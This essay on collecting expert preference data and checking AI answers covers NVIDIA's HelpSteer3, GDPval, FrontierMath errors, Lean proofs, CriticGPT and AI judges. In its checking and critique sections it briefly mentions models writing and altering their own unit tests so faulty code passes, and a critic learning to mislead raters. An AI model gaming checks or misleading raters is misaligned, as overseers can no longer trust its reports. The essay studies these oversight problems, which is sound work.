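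A wrong label is easier to fix than a missing prompt, because someone better qualified can judge the same answers again. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* contains no preference labels, but it argues that the prompts are valuable by themselves because newer models can generate new answers to them. A developer could likewise keep the antibiotic question until a qualified rater is available. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA gives users' prompts to specialist raters, and other projects give ordinary raters help from AI.

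Until a judge is available, it is safest to leave the question out of the training data. Reinforcement learning needs no human label for it, but the reward model may have little basis for scoring answers about drug interactions, in which case the chat model would learn to follow guesses.

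## Hiring experts to write, judge and set criteria

A pharmacist could judge answers to the antibiotic question that other raters have to skip or guess at. A developer could hire her to write questions about drugs and judge the answers, or to judge answers to users' questions. She could also list what a good answer must contain, so that someone else can judge the answers.

Like any other rater, the pharmacist will probably avoid questions she can't judge if she chooses them herself. If users choose the questions instead, some will be about surgery or tax, and the developer will also need a surgeon and an accountant.

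### Experts who judge their own prompts

Mercor recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers. Under its *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for instructing raters, each rater receives a set of topics in their own field. The rater writes a prompt on a topic, ranks the model's responses and explains the ranking.

Assigning topics removes some of the freedom that Anthropic's workers had in 2022. A lawyer assigned commercial leases has to ask about leases, but she can still choose the part of the subject she knows best, and she has little reason to ask something that would take her an afternoon to check. Her expertise ceiling is higher than an ordinary rater's, but it still affects which questions she writes.

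Mercor also tells raters to write open-ended prompts and to avoid yes/no questions and overly specific queries, because these limit the depth of the response. This would discourage questions like "Can he take both, or should the dose change?", even though the person asking needs a specific answer. Professionals' requests can be just as narrow. Scale AI's study of professions found that people in law and policy often wanted help refining a text. A lawyer following Mercor's advice would be more likely to ask for an overview of break clauses than for a correction to the one she is working on.

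Developers can pay experts to write harder questions. Epoch AI, a research organization, did this for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. According to Scientific American, a mathematician earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, couldn't solve. To speed up the work, Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians together for a weekend in groups of six. A flat fee encourages experts to write quick questions, and a reward like this one counters that. But the mathematicians still looked for problems they could solve themselves, so the questions were still limited by their writers' expertise, though now at the level of research mathematics.

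### Specialists who judge users' prompts

Mercor describes a separate workflow for developers who already have prompts, in which experts only rank the responses. NVIDIA used this arrangement for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with users' prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions helped judge the dataset's 40,476 pairs. Each pair received at least three ratings, so each person gave about 19 or more on average.

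NVIDIA divided the prompts into four subsets and set a different entry requirement for each.

| Subset | Pairs | Source of prompts | Requirement for raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | No specialist requirement |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | WildChat | A degree in a relevant subject |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Work experience in software engineering |
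| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Fluency in the language |

The STEM and Code subsets, which required subject knowledge, make up 34% of the pairs. NVIDIA chose the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity, which should have limited the share of simple requests. It then had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer each prompt.

The raters could search the web to check facts, but could not use AI tools or sources behind a paywall. Searching raises the expertise ceiling for any rater willing to spend the time. It helps less in professions such as law, where much of the reference material is in paid databases.

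Raters still wouldn't judge answers to the antibiotic question, because NVIDIA told them to flag and skip every request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever the user's purpose. There may be good reasons for this rule, since bad labels on these subjects could hurt people. But it excludes much of what people would ask a pharmacist or a lawyer from a dataset built around specialists. The tenant's question about ending her lease would be excluded too, as would the lease itself if it contained her real name and address.

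Long documents are also missing. NVIDIA limited the conversation before the final response to 2,000 words, which is too short to include a 60-page lease. The average was 2,638 characters, or perhaps 450 words, far longer than the prompts in the older datasets.

### How far NVIDIA's specialists agreed

NVIDIA measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Weighted kappa for the whole dataset was 0.890, which usually indicates very strong agreement.

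NVIDIA calculated this high figure after removing the ratings that disagreed most, and gives the filtering as one reason the figure is high. Such filtering can have a very large effect on the figure. Raters chose one of six scores, from -3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also reject both responses, and NVIDIA dropped any pair that at least one rater had rejected. For the other pairs, it kept the three ratings closest to one another, and deleted the pair if those three were more than two points apart.

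Suppose five raters score a pair of responses -3, -2, 1, 2 and 3, where positive scores favor the second response. NVIDIA's procedure keeps 1, 2 and 3, and records that the second response is better. The remaining ratings make the raters look as if they agreed, although two of the five preferred the first response.

In fact, the rule about two points can never delete a pair with five ratings. At least three of the five must fall on the same side, and ratings on the same side are at most two points apart. So consider what would happen if all five raters chose at random. Weighted kappa is approximately

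kappa = 1 - (average squared gap between two ratings of the same pair) / (average squared gap between ratings of unrelated pairs)

For random ratings that pass the filter, the first average is about 1.03 and the second about 9.3, which gives a kappa of 0.89, the same as NVIDIA's figure. With only three random raters per pair, the filter would delete about 72% of the pairs, and kappa on the rest would be about 0.83.

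Reward models trained on the choices of NVIDIA's raters did well on independent tests, so the raters were not choosing at random. But a kappa of 0.89 after this filter doesn't show that the specialists could judge the answers. Agreement on the unfiltered ratings would be much more informative, especially if NVIDIA reported it separately for easy and difficult prompts.

The instructions for ties create another problem. Raters were told to slightly prefer the shorter of two responses they considered equal. When specialists reach their ceiling, two responses may well look equal to them. If they follow the instruction, they will all choose the shorter one, and their agreement will reflect its length.

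### What the reward models learned from specialists

NVIDIA tested its reward models on JudgeBench, which uses pairs of similar answers to difficult questions, and on RM-Bench. For part of RM-Bench, researchers inserted an error into a correct answer, sometimes by changing a single word. The best earlier reward models had scored 64.3% on JudgeBench and 70.1% on RM-Bench.

The figures below are the percentage of pairs on which each reward model chose the correct answer. All of these models output only a score. HelpSteer2-Preference is NVIDIA's previous dataset.

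| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General, STEM and Code | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| General only | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| STEM only | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| All four subsets | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |

The two best scores in the table, 82.4% and 73.7%, came from different models. The model that scored 82.4% was trained only on data from people whom NVIDIA's supplier had selected for their languages, so its score should not be credited to scientific or programming expertise. NVIDIA also trained reward models that write a critique before giving a score. The best of these reached 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, but even a single attempt took more than 100 times as much computing. Averaging 32 attempts raised the scores to 85.5% and 78.6%.

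The comparison between General and STEM is more relevant to a developer because both sets of prompts came from WildChat. The STEM model did about as well as the General model with roughly a quarter of the pairs. Perhaps a specialist's judgment is as useful as several ordinary ones, or perhaps the extra General pairs added little. The scores can't show which, because the prompts differed as well as the raters. The two groups of raters may also have overlapped. About 57% of the General raters and 59% of the STEM raters were in the United States, with 17% of each in Britain and 10–11% in Canada. The shares would be similar if many of the same people did both jobs, though the similarity could also come from how the supplier recruited.

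NVIDIA could have isolated the value of expertise by having General raters and STEM specialists judge the same pairs, then training one reward model on each group's choices. Without such a comparison, it's hard to say how much a developer gains by paying for raters with degrees.

The model trained only on software engineers' choices scored a surprisingly low 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, barely better than guessing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* offers a plausible explanation. NVIDIA had asked the engineers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, while JudgeBench tested only whether it worked. Competition programmers often leave out comments, so a model trained on workplace standards could rate a correct solution lower. Experts can apply only the criteria they are given, so a model developer who wants correctness to come first has to say so in the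 criteria.

Hiring specialists also did not stop the reward model from relying on length. On RM-Bench, the model trained on General, STEM and Code chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise. This fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer, and to 54.9% when it also had headings, lists and bold text. The multilingual model fell only from 84.7% to 76.7% between the first and last of these conditions. The raters may have rewarded detail because detailed answers were usually better, but the reward model also applied that preference where the detailed answer was wrong, as it did with confidence.

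NVIDIA also used the reward models to train a version of Llama 3.3. On Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts from real users, the chat model's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the General, STEM and Code reward model, and to 69.8 with the multilingual one. Language models judged the responses, and they can favour longer and neater answers too, so some of the improvement may be in style.

### Professionals who set the tasks

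Hiring some experts to write tasks and others to judge the resulting work avoids some of these difficulties. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for a test of professional work. The test isn't preference data for training, but the experts judge in much the same way, by comparing two or more pieces of work.

The full test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has released 220 of them. The tasks are based on work products such as a legal brief or an engineering blueprint. The experts needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants.

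Each expert wrote a request based on their own work, supplied any files it required and produced the finished work that served as the human answer. A language model flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as ones that would take five minutes. Human reviewers then reviewed each task an average of five times. One reviewer, from the expert's occupation, confirmed that a colleague could complete the task with the information provided.

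Hiring experts is a good way to get past the expertise ceiling of the general public. A typical task in OpenAI's study took a professional about seven hours, and more than two-thirds of the tasks came with at least one file to read. The judges spent more than an hour on an average comparison, whereas the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage.

Because a colleague had to be able to do each task, Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded work that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or conversations with other people. That would rule out a lawyer advising a client whose real worry emerges only after several questions. Expert judges rated about 89% of the tasks as well specified, a share few would expect among WildChat's messages. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length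 by leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data.

So professionals wrote harder tasks than crowdworkers do, but tidier ones than their clients would send. A developer who wants a reward model to handle vague requests from worried tenants would still need requests written by tenants.

### Experts who disagree

The experts who judged GDPval often disagreed. OpenAI scored each judgment 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, then calculated

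agreement = the average of 1 - |first expert's score - second expert's score|

The result was 70.8%. Two people choosing the winner by coin toss would score 50%, and two picking at random among the three options would score 56%. Under the simple model applied earlier to Anthropic's 63%, the GDPval experts shared a reason for their choice on about 42% of comparisons.

This agreement rate is about the same as the 73% that OpenAI measured among ordinary raters for InstructGPT. The comparison isn't fair, since the GDPval experts were judging hours of professional work and the earlier raters mostly short answers. But a developer still can't treat labels as settled just because the people who gave them have 14 years' experience.

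The researchers also took tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to the human's and asked other experts from the same occupation how bad it was. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. In another 29%, the expert rated it bad or catastrophic, with about 3% rated catastrophic for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. The most common rating was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but the human's was stronger.

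Some of this disagreement is about taste. Experts considered structure, style and appearance as well as accuracy, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Two accountants can agree that every figure in two reports is correct and still prefer different ones. The experts' written explanations can help a developer training a reward model distinguish disagreements about taste from disagreements about accuracy, which matters because "the layout is cramped" and "the tax treatment is wrong" call for different responses.

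### Rubrics that other people can apply

An expert who writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points, can apply her knowledge once per prompt rather than to every pair of answers. For the antibiotic question, a pharmacist might write a rubric like this invented one.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks for the names of the blood thinner and the antibiotic | 5 |
| Advises checking with a pharmacist or doctor before the first dose | 3 |
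| Explains that he may need a blood test within days | 2 |
| States that he can take both without knowing which drugs they are | -8 |

A rater with no medical training could use this list, and so could a language model. The reassuring answer, that the father can safely take both, would score -8 however fluent it was.

Suppose the pharmacist needs an hour to write the rubric and 15 minutes to judge a pair without one. If other people's time costs little, the rubric is cheaper once there are more than four pairs to judge. Developers who collect answers from each new version of a model would quickly have more than that.

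The savings depend on how well the pharmacist anticipates the mistakes. If an answer meets the first three criteria but then recommends halving the blood thinner in the meantime, it gets all ten points. A rater relying on the rubric would miss this mistake, though a pharmacist would notice it. New versions of a model may also make mistakes the rubric doesn't cover, so an expert has to keep reading some of the answers.

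Snorkel AI, another company that supplies data to AI developers, has made GDPWorks, a set of professional tasks with rubrics. According to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), it adds 83 tasks to GDPval's public set and covers 36 more occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The median task comes with six reference files, compared with one for GDPval, and takes an expert an estimated four hours.

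*Joules-to-GDP* puts the median time for GDPval's public tasks at 2.34 hours, while OpenAI's figure for them is five hours, so such estimates are rough. GDPWorks has just over two tasks per occupation, so it can't cover much of what a purchasing manager does. Its creators plan to release the rubrics, but the study's results use only the GDPval tasks, so they don't show how well the rubrics work.

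OpenAI took a different approach to saving experts' time on GDPval, training a language model to compare two pieces of work as the professionals did. The model agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. It was less reliable on work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because it was based on GPT-5 and favoured answers like its own. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts.

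### The price of an expert's time

In GDPval, experts took an average of 109 minutes to judge a task they hadn't seen before. OpenAI estimated that this cost $86 per task, based on the median wage for each occupation.

For the main results, OpenAI had each model attempt each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt. That makes 1,980 judgments per model, which would cost about $170,000 at $86 each. The true cost may have been lower, because experts work faster on a task they already know and could rank several pieces of work together. But people with 14 years' experience usually earn more than the median, and the estimate leaves out recruitment and task writing.

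Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. At the same $86 each, a million would cost $86 million. A developer could reduce this by choosing shorter tasks, but an expert's time adds least on those. It makes more sense to buy expert judgments for the prompts that other raters skip, if the developer has kept a list of them.

Leading developers evidently think some of this work is worth paying for. NVIDIA pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data even though they had the strongest language models. xAI advertised for "tutors" directly, while others went through suppliers. This is reasonable evidence that models hadn't replaced experts, but it doesn't show what the experts did, which may have been comparing answers, writing prompts or building tests like GDPval.

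Suppliers say less about pay. Scale AI, which recruited the raters for three of NVIDIA's four subsets, bases its rates on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living. Translated, which recruited for the multilingual subset, says that active workers earn at least their local minimum wage. A developer couldn't work out from either statement what it would cost to hire a surgeon.

### Errors near the edge of a field

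More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems for *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), and expert reviewers checked each one for errors and ambiguity. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 1 problem in 20 still needed correcting.

That estimate was far too low for the later collection. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. The corrected version came out on June 12, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems.

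| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4, the hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the correction | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

Epoch AI removed 14% of the hardest problems, compared with less than 2% of the others, even though the hardest problems didn't have more errors overall. Epoch AI doesn't explain why. Perhaps a mistake in research-level mathematics more often makes the whole problem unusable.

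The gap between 5% and 42% has several possible causes. The collection had grown since 2024, the two reviews may have counted different things as errors, and the second had help from much better AI systems. A reviewer who follows the author's solution step by step can also accept the same false step. Even the first public example problem contained an error. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed that its statement had included a nonsensical formula, which a reader had pointed out, apparently before anyone else.

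Paying for problems that a model fails can raise the share with wrong official answers. Suppose mathematicians submit 1,000 problems, 50 of them with a wrong official answer, and the model solves 80% of the 950 sound ones. It fails the other 190, and it also "fails" all 50 flawed problems because its answers never match the official ones. So flawed problems rise from 5% of the submissions to 21% of those that earn a payment. The $7,500 payments went mainly toward the hardest tier, where errors were no more common, so this effect can't be the main reason for FrontierMath's 42%. But it could happen to any developer who buys expert prompts because the current model gets them wrong.

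Expertise is also narrow. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at some of the research-level problems. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, he said they were "all not really in my area" and that he had no idea how to solve them. If a developer asked raters for a mathematics degree, as NVIDIA asked for degrees in relevant STEM subjects, most of them would be much less equipped than Gowers to solve such problems.

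Even specialists in the right area may need a long time to judge an answer. After OpenAI posted its models' solutions to ten research problems, its chief scientist said he and his colleagues believed six had a high chance of being correct. Scientific American reported that mathematicians had already found possible holes in at least one of the six. Several submissions had seemed credible at first, and experts would need days to vet them all properly. A mathematician with an hour for each comparison, as in GDPval, might well have approved some of the wrong ones.

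## Checking answers that raters cannot judge unaided

After hearing from specialists, OpenAI said that at least five of its solutions to the ten research problems were likely to be correct and that one it had been confident about was wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Training a model on long proofs would take far more of that review. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," the mathematician Terence Tao said in 2025, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

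A prompt above a rater's expertise ceiling can still be useful for training if checking the answer doesn't depend on the rater's knowledge alone. A computer can run a program or verify a formal proof. An AI model can point a rater to a suspected mistake, or judge the answer in the rater's place.

### Testing code by running it

To train Llama 3, Meta produced about a million coding conversations without having people write or judge them. The conversations were examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the checks on them determined which answers the model learned to imitate.

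Meta began with random snippets of existing code and had a model write a programming problem inspired by each one. This brought in unusual subjects that an annotator might never have thought of. Llama 3 then wrote a solution. A parser and a linter checked the code for faults such as syntax errors without running it. The model also wrote unit tests, which run code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. If the solution failed any of these checks, the model received the error messages and tried again. Meta kept only the conversations that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them.

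The choice of problem and the checks didn't depend on what an annotator knew. The checks seem to have mattered, because in Meta's first experiments, training the largest Llama 3 model on its own output didn't help and could make the model worse. Meta therefore added feedback from running the code.

But the same model wrote the solution and the tests, and it could change the tests when they failed. Suppose a program has to find the day each month's rent is due, which the problem defines as the last working day. If the model overlooks the word "working", its tests will also check for the last day of the month, and the wrong program will pass. Meta claimed only to approximate correctness. Tests from another source would avoid this error, but two simple tests, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, are not enough.

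Running code also shows little about whether an explanation of it is good. For tasks such as explaining and documenting code, Meta generated about 1.2 million more conversations through backtranslation. For example, Llama 3 wrote documentation for an existing program, then tried to recreate the program from the documentation alone. Meta had the model compare the result with the original and kept the examples it scored highest. Documentation that omits an important step will probably lead to a program without that step. But the method favours documentation that a language model can follow, which a programmer might find tedious.

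### Building answers from parts of a long document

A summary of a lease can't be tested by running it, as code can, and Meta had found that annotators took too long to read long documents. It instead split documents into pieces of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, which were short enough for an earlier version of Llama 3 to handle. The earlier model wrote questions and answers about randomly chosen pieces, and the new model trained on them with the whole document attached. For summaries, the earlier model summarized each piece and then summarized the summaries.

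Meta could be surer of the correct answers to questions about software projects. It removed a file that at least five others relied on, then asked the model to identify those files and write the missing code. The other files list the code they depend on, and the deleted file contains the missing code, so Meta already had both answers.

A 60-page lease might be split into four pieces. The model can write a good question about the date of the next rent review because that date appears in one piece. But the tenant's right to leave early may depend on a clause on page 10 and a condition on page 50, and a question based on a single piece will miss the connection. Summarizing the summaries can also lose the condition if it looked unimportant in its own piece. Meta used the summaries to generate questions that required understanding the whole document, but these questions couldn't cover anything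 the summaries had left out.

Fine-tuning Llama 3 only on short examples caused significant losses on long documents, but later preference training on short prompts did not. Meta suspects this is because preference training updated the model fewer times. A developer who trained for much longer on short preference pairs might therefore see similar losses.

### Formal proofs and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

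Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language, and a computer then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. The person running the check doesn't need to understand the proof. A proof that passes covers every case in the theorem, whereas a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each group has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean version.

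The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign if the formal proof followed the written one.

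Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he was worried about the proofs without Lean versions. OpenAI had avoided this problem in August, when it released ten results with complete Lean proofs (Quartz, 2026).

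Lean checks only what someone has translated into it, and the translation can differ from the original. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ - x² - x + 1 is never negative when x is -1 or more, and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The statement is true because the expression equals (x - 1)²(x + 1), but the faulty proof factored it as (x - 1)(x + 1)², which is -1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The chatbot replied with a proof that used the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, but this did not show that the user's proof was correct.

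The researchers found similar differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves less. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI explains the differences by saying that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

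Lean can confirm that a theorem is true even if the written proof contains mistakes. Many people who ask for a proof want one they can read, and a training reward based only on the Lean version wouldn't penalize errors in the written one. Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean also has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the question, though this takes much less time than checking a hundred-page proof.

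Writing the Lean version of a proof no longer has to take long. OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes solution and another 17 formalizing and verifying it, according to company figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

### Critiques that point to a mistake

When a computer can't check an answer, a developer can give the rater a list of suspected mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write such critiques of code.

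Training a critic requires raters to judge critiques, which is hard if they can't find the mistakes themselves. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor described the bug and then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they had planted the bug, contractors could tell whether a critique had found it, even if they would have missed it in someone else's code. Critics trained without the inserted bugs performed much worse.

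Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to contractors' critiques 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs and more than 80% of the time on inserted ones. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, but McAleese and colleagues thought their shorter reviews mattered more. CriticGPT's critiques may therefore make up for a lack of thoroughness as much as a lack of knowledge.

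OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of answers rated flawless by that much only 6% of the time. The gap probably overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgment, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed criticism that was wrong.

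CriticGPT did sometimes report bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false reports. OpenAI controlled the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + b × number of passages criticized

A larger b favours longer critiques. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and deleted the comments they rejected caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports.

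How much a critique helps depends on whether the rater can check it. If the critique is that a lease summary omits a condition on page 50, the rater can check that page in a minute instead of spending an hour or two reading the whole lease. If the critique is that an antibiotic strengthens the effect of a blood thinner, a rater without a reference book has to decide whether to believe it without checking.

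Later experiments give some support to the idea that people can check answers they couldn't have produced. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested people and a small AI model on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. The model got about 46% right, and people answering by themselves did worse. People critiquing the model's answers reached 53%, and 56% when they went on to critique critiques. They still got more than four in ten questions wrong, and their confidence tended to rise from stage to stage, which doesn't help on those questions.

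The benefit can also fade. In one set of experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), AI assistance stopped helping raters once they got better at the task. A developer would have to keep testing whether the assistant still helped.

An assistant may also lack the same information as the model it is checking. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), GPT-4 gave people guidance on researching claims that GPT-4 had made. If the missing information includes an interaction between two drugs, the assistant's guidance is unlikely to include checking for it.

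A critic could learn to mislead, as the model did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Inserted bugs offer some protection, because the contractor knows what the critique should have found. But McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training a chat model on assisted raters' choices would make it better, because the experiment was too expensive. They warned that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

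### AI judges in place of raters

A developer can also have a language model judge the answers instead of a rater. The model may draw on far more pharmacology than an ordinary rater knows, and it can process a lease in seconds.

Meta did this for coding answers that it couldn't always test by running, such as those containing pseudo-code (an outline of a program for human readers). This was the filter that kept only answers with full marks and removed too many challenging prompts. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 200 of 1,000 prompts are hard, and the judge gives full marks to 90% of the answers to easy prompts but only 40% of the answers to hard ones. That leaves 720 easy prompts and 80 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 20% to 10%. Because models answer hard prompts wrongly more often, even a judge that marks every answer correctly can recreate the shortage of hard prompts that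 came from raters' limited expertise.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. High agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are safe, a judge that passes every answer will agree with the experts 90% of the time but catch none of the unsafe ones.

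In one of the studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time. The 83% may mean little, because if a judge and three experts all answered yes or no by tossing coins, the judge would match at least one expert 87.5% of the time and the majority 50% of the time. The study may have had more answer options or a different number of experts, but a developer should still ask how often the judge agrees with the majority.

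Judges do better when they have a correct answer to compare with. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI memory, supplied a reference answer for each question, and its judge matched human labels in 93% of 300 cases. A pharmacist could write a reference answer about the antibiotic, just as she could write a rubric, but the developer would again have to pay for her time.

Experts' own disagreements make it hard to say how good a judge is. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to label how chat models respond when a user disputes a claim. The judge agreed with one expert about as well as a second expert did (kappas of 0.52 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement), though neither figure is high. *Thomson* (2026) points out that if experts' labels are inconsistent, a developer can't reliably validate a judge against them, however well designed the judge is.

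AI judges can also favour longer answers or ones that resemble their own, and a single judge is likely to repeat a mistake on every similar pair.

The judge may also lack the necessary expertise. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that when a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results in OpenAI's October release, the model replied that the result was "a serious hallucination". The model may have been right, or it may have failed to follow a proof by a more capable model. Finding out would take a Lean proof or a specialist.

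### What still depends on human preferences

Even with all these checks, Meta relied on human choices throughout Llama 3's training. In each of six rounds, raters compared new answers, and Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available. Meta then used the reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to each of the raters' prompts as fine-tuning examples, and ended the round by training Llama 3 directly on recent comparisons. Tests screened the million coding conversations, but people's preferences still shaped the answers in general English, which made up most of the comparisons.

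Llama 3 dates from 2024, and developers may rely less on human choices now. But some choices would still need human judgment, however many answers a computer could check. When two programs pass every test, an engineer will still prefer the one she can maintain. The proof checker Lean accepts correct proofs even if they are unreadable. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, dismissed some of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts as AI rubbish, Infobae reported. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Comparing two correct proofs for clarity or importance takes a mathematician, so the expertise ceiling applies to these preferences too.

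A rater's lack of expertise matters less for the antibiotic question once someone has checked the facts. Suppose a pharmacist has confirmed that two answers give sound advice. One lists every complication that bleeding can cause, while the other calmly explains what to ask before the first dose. A rater with no medical training can choose between them as well as the pharmacist can, and perhaps better, because the person who asked probably has no medical training either.
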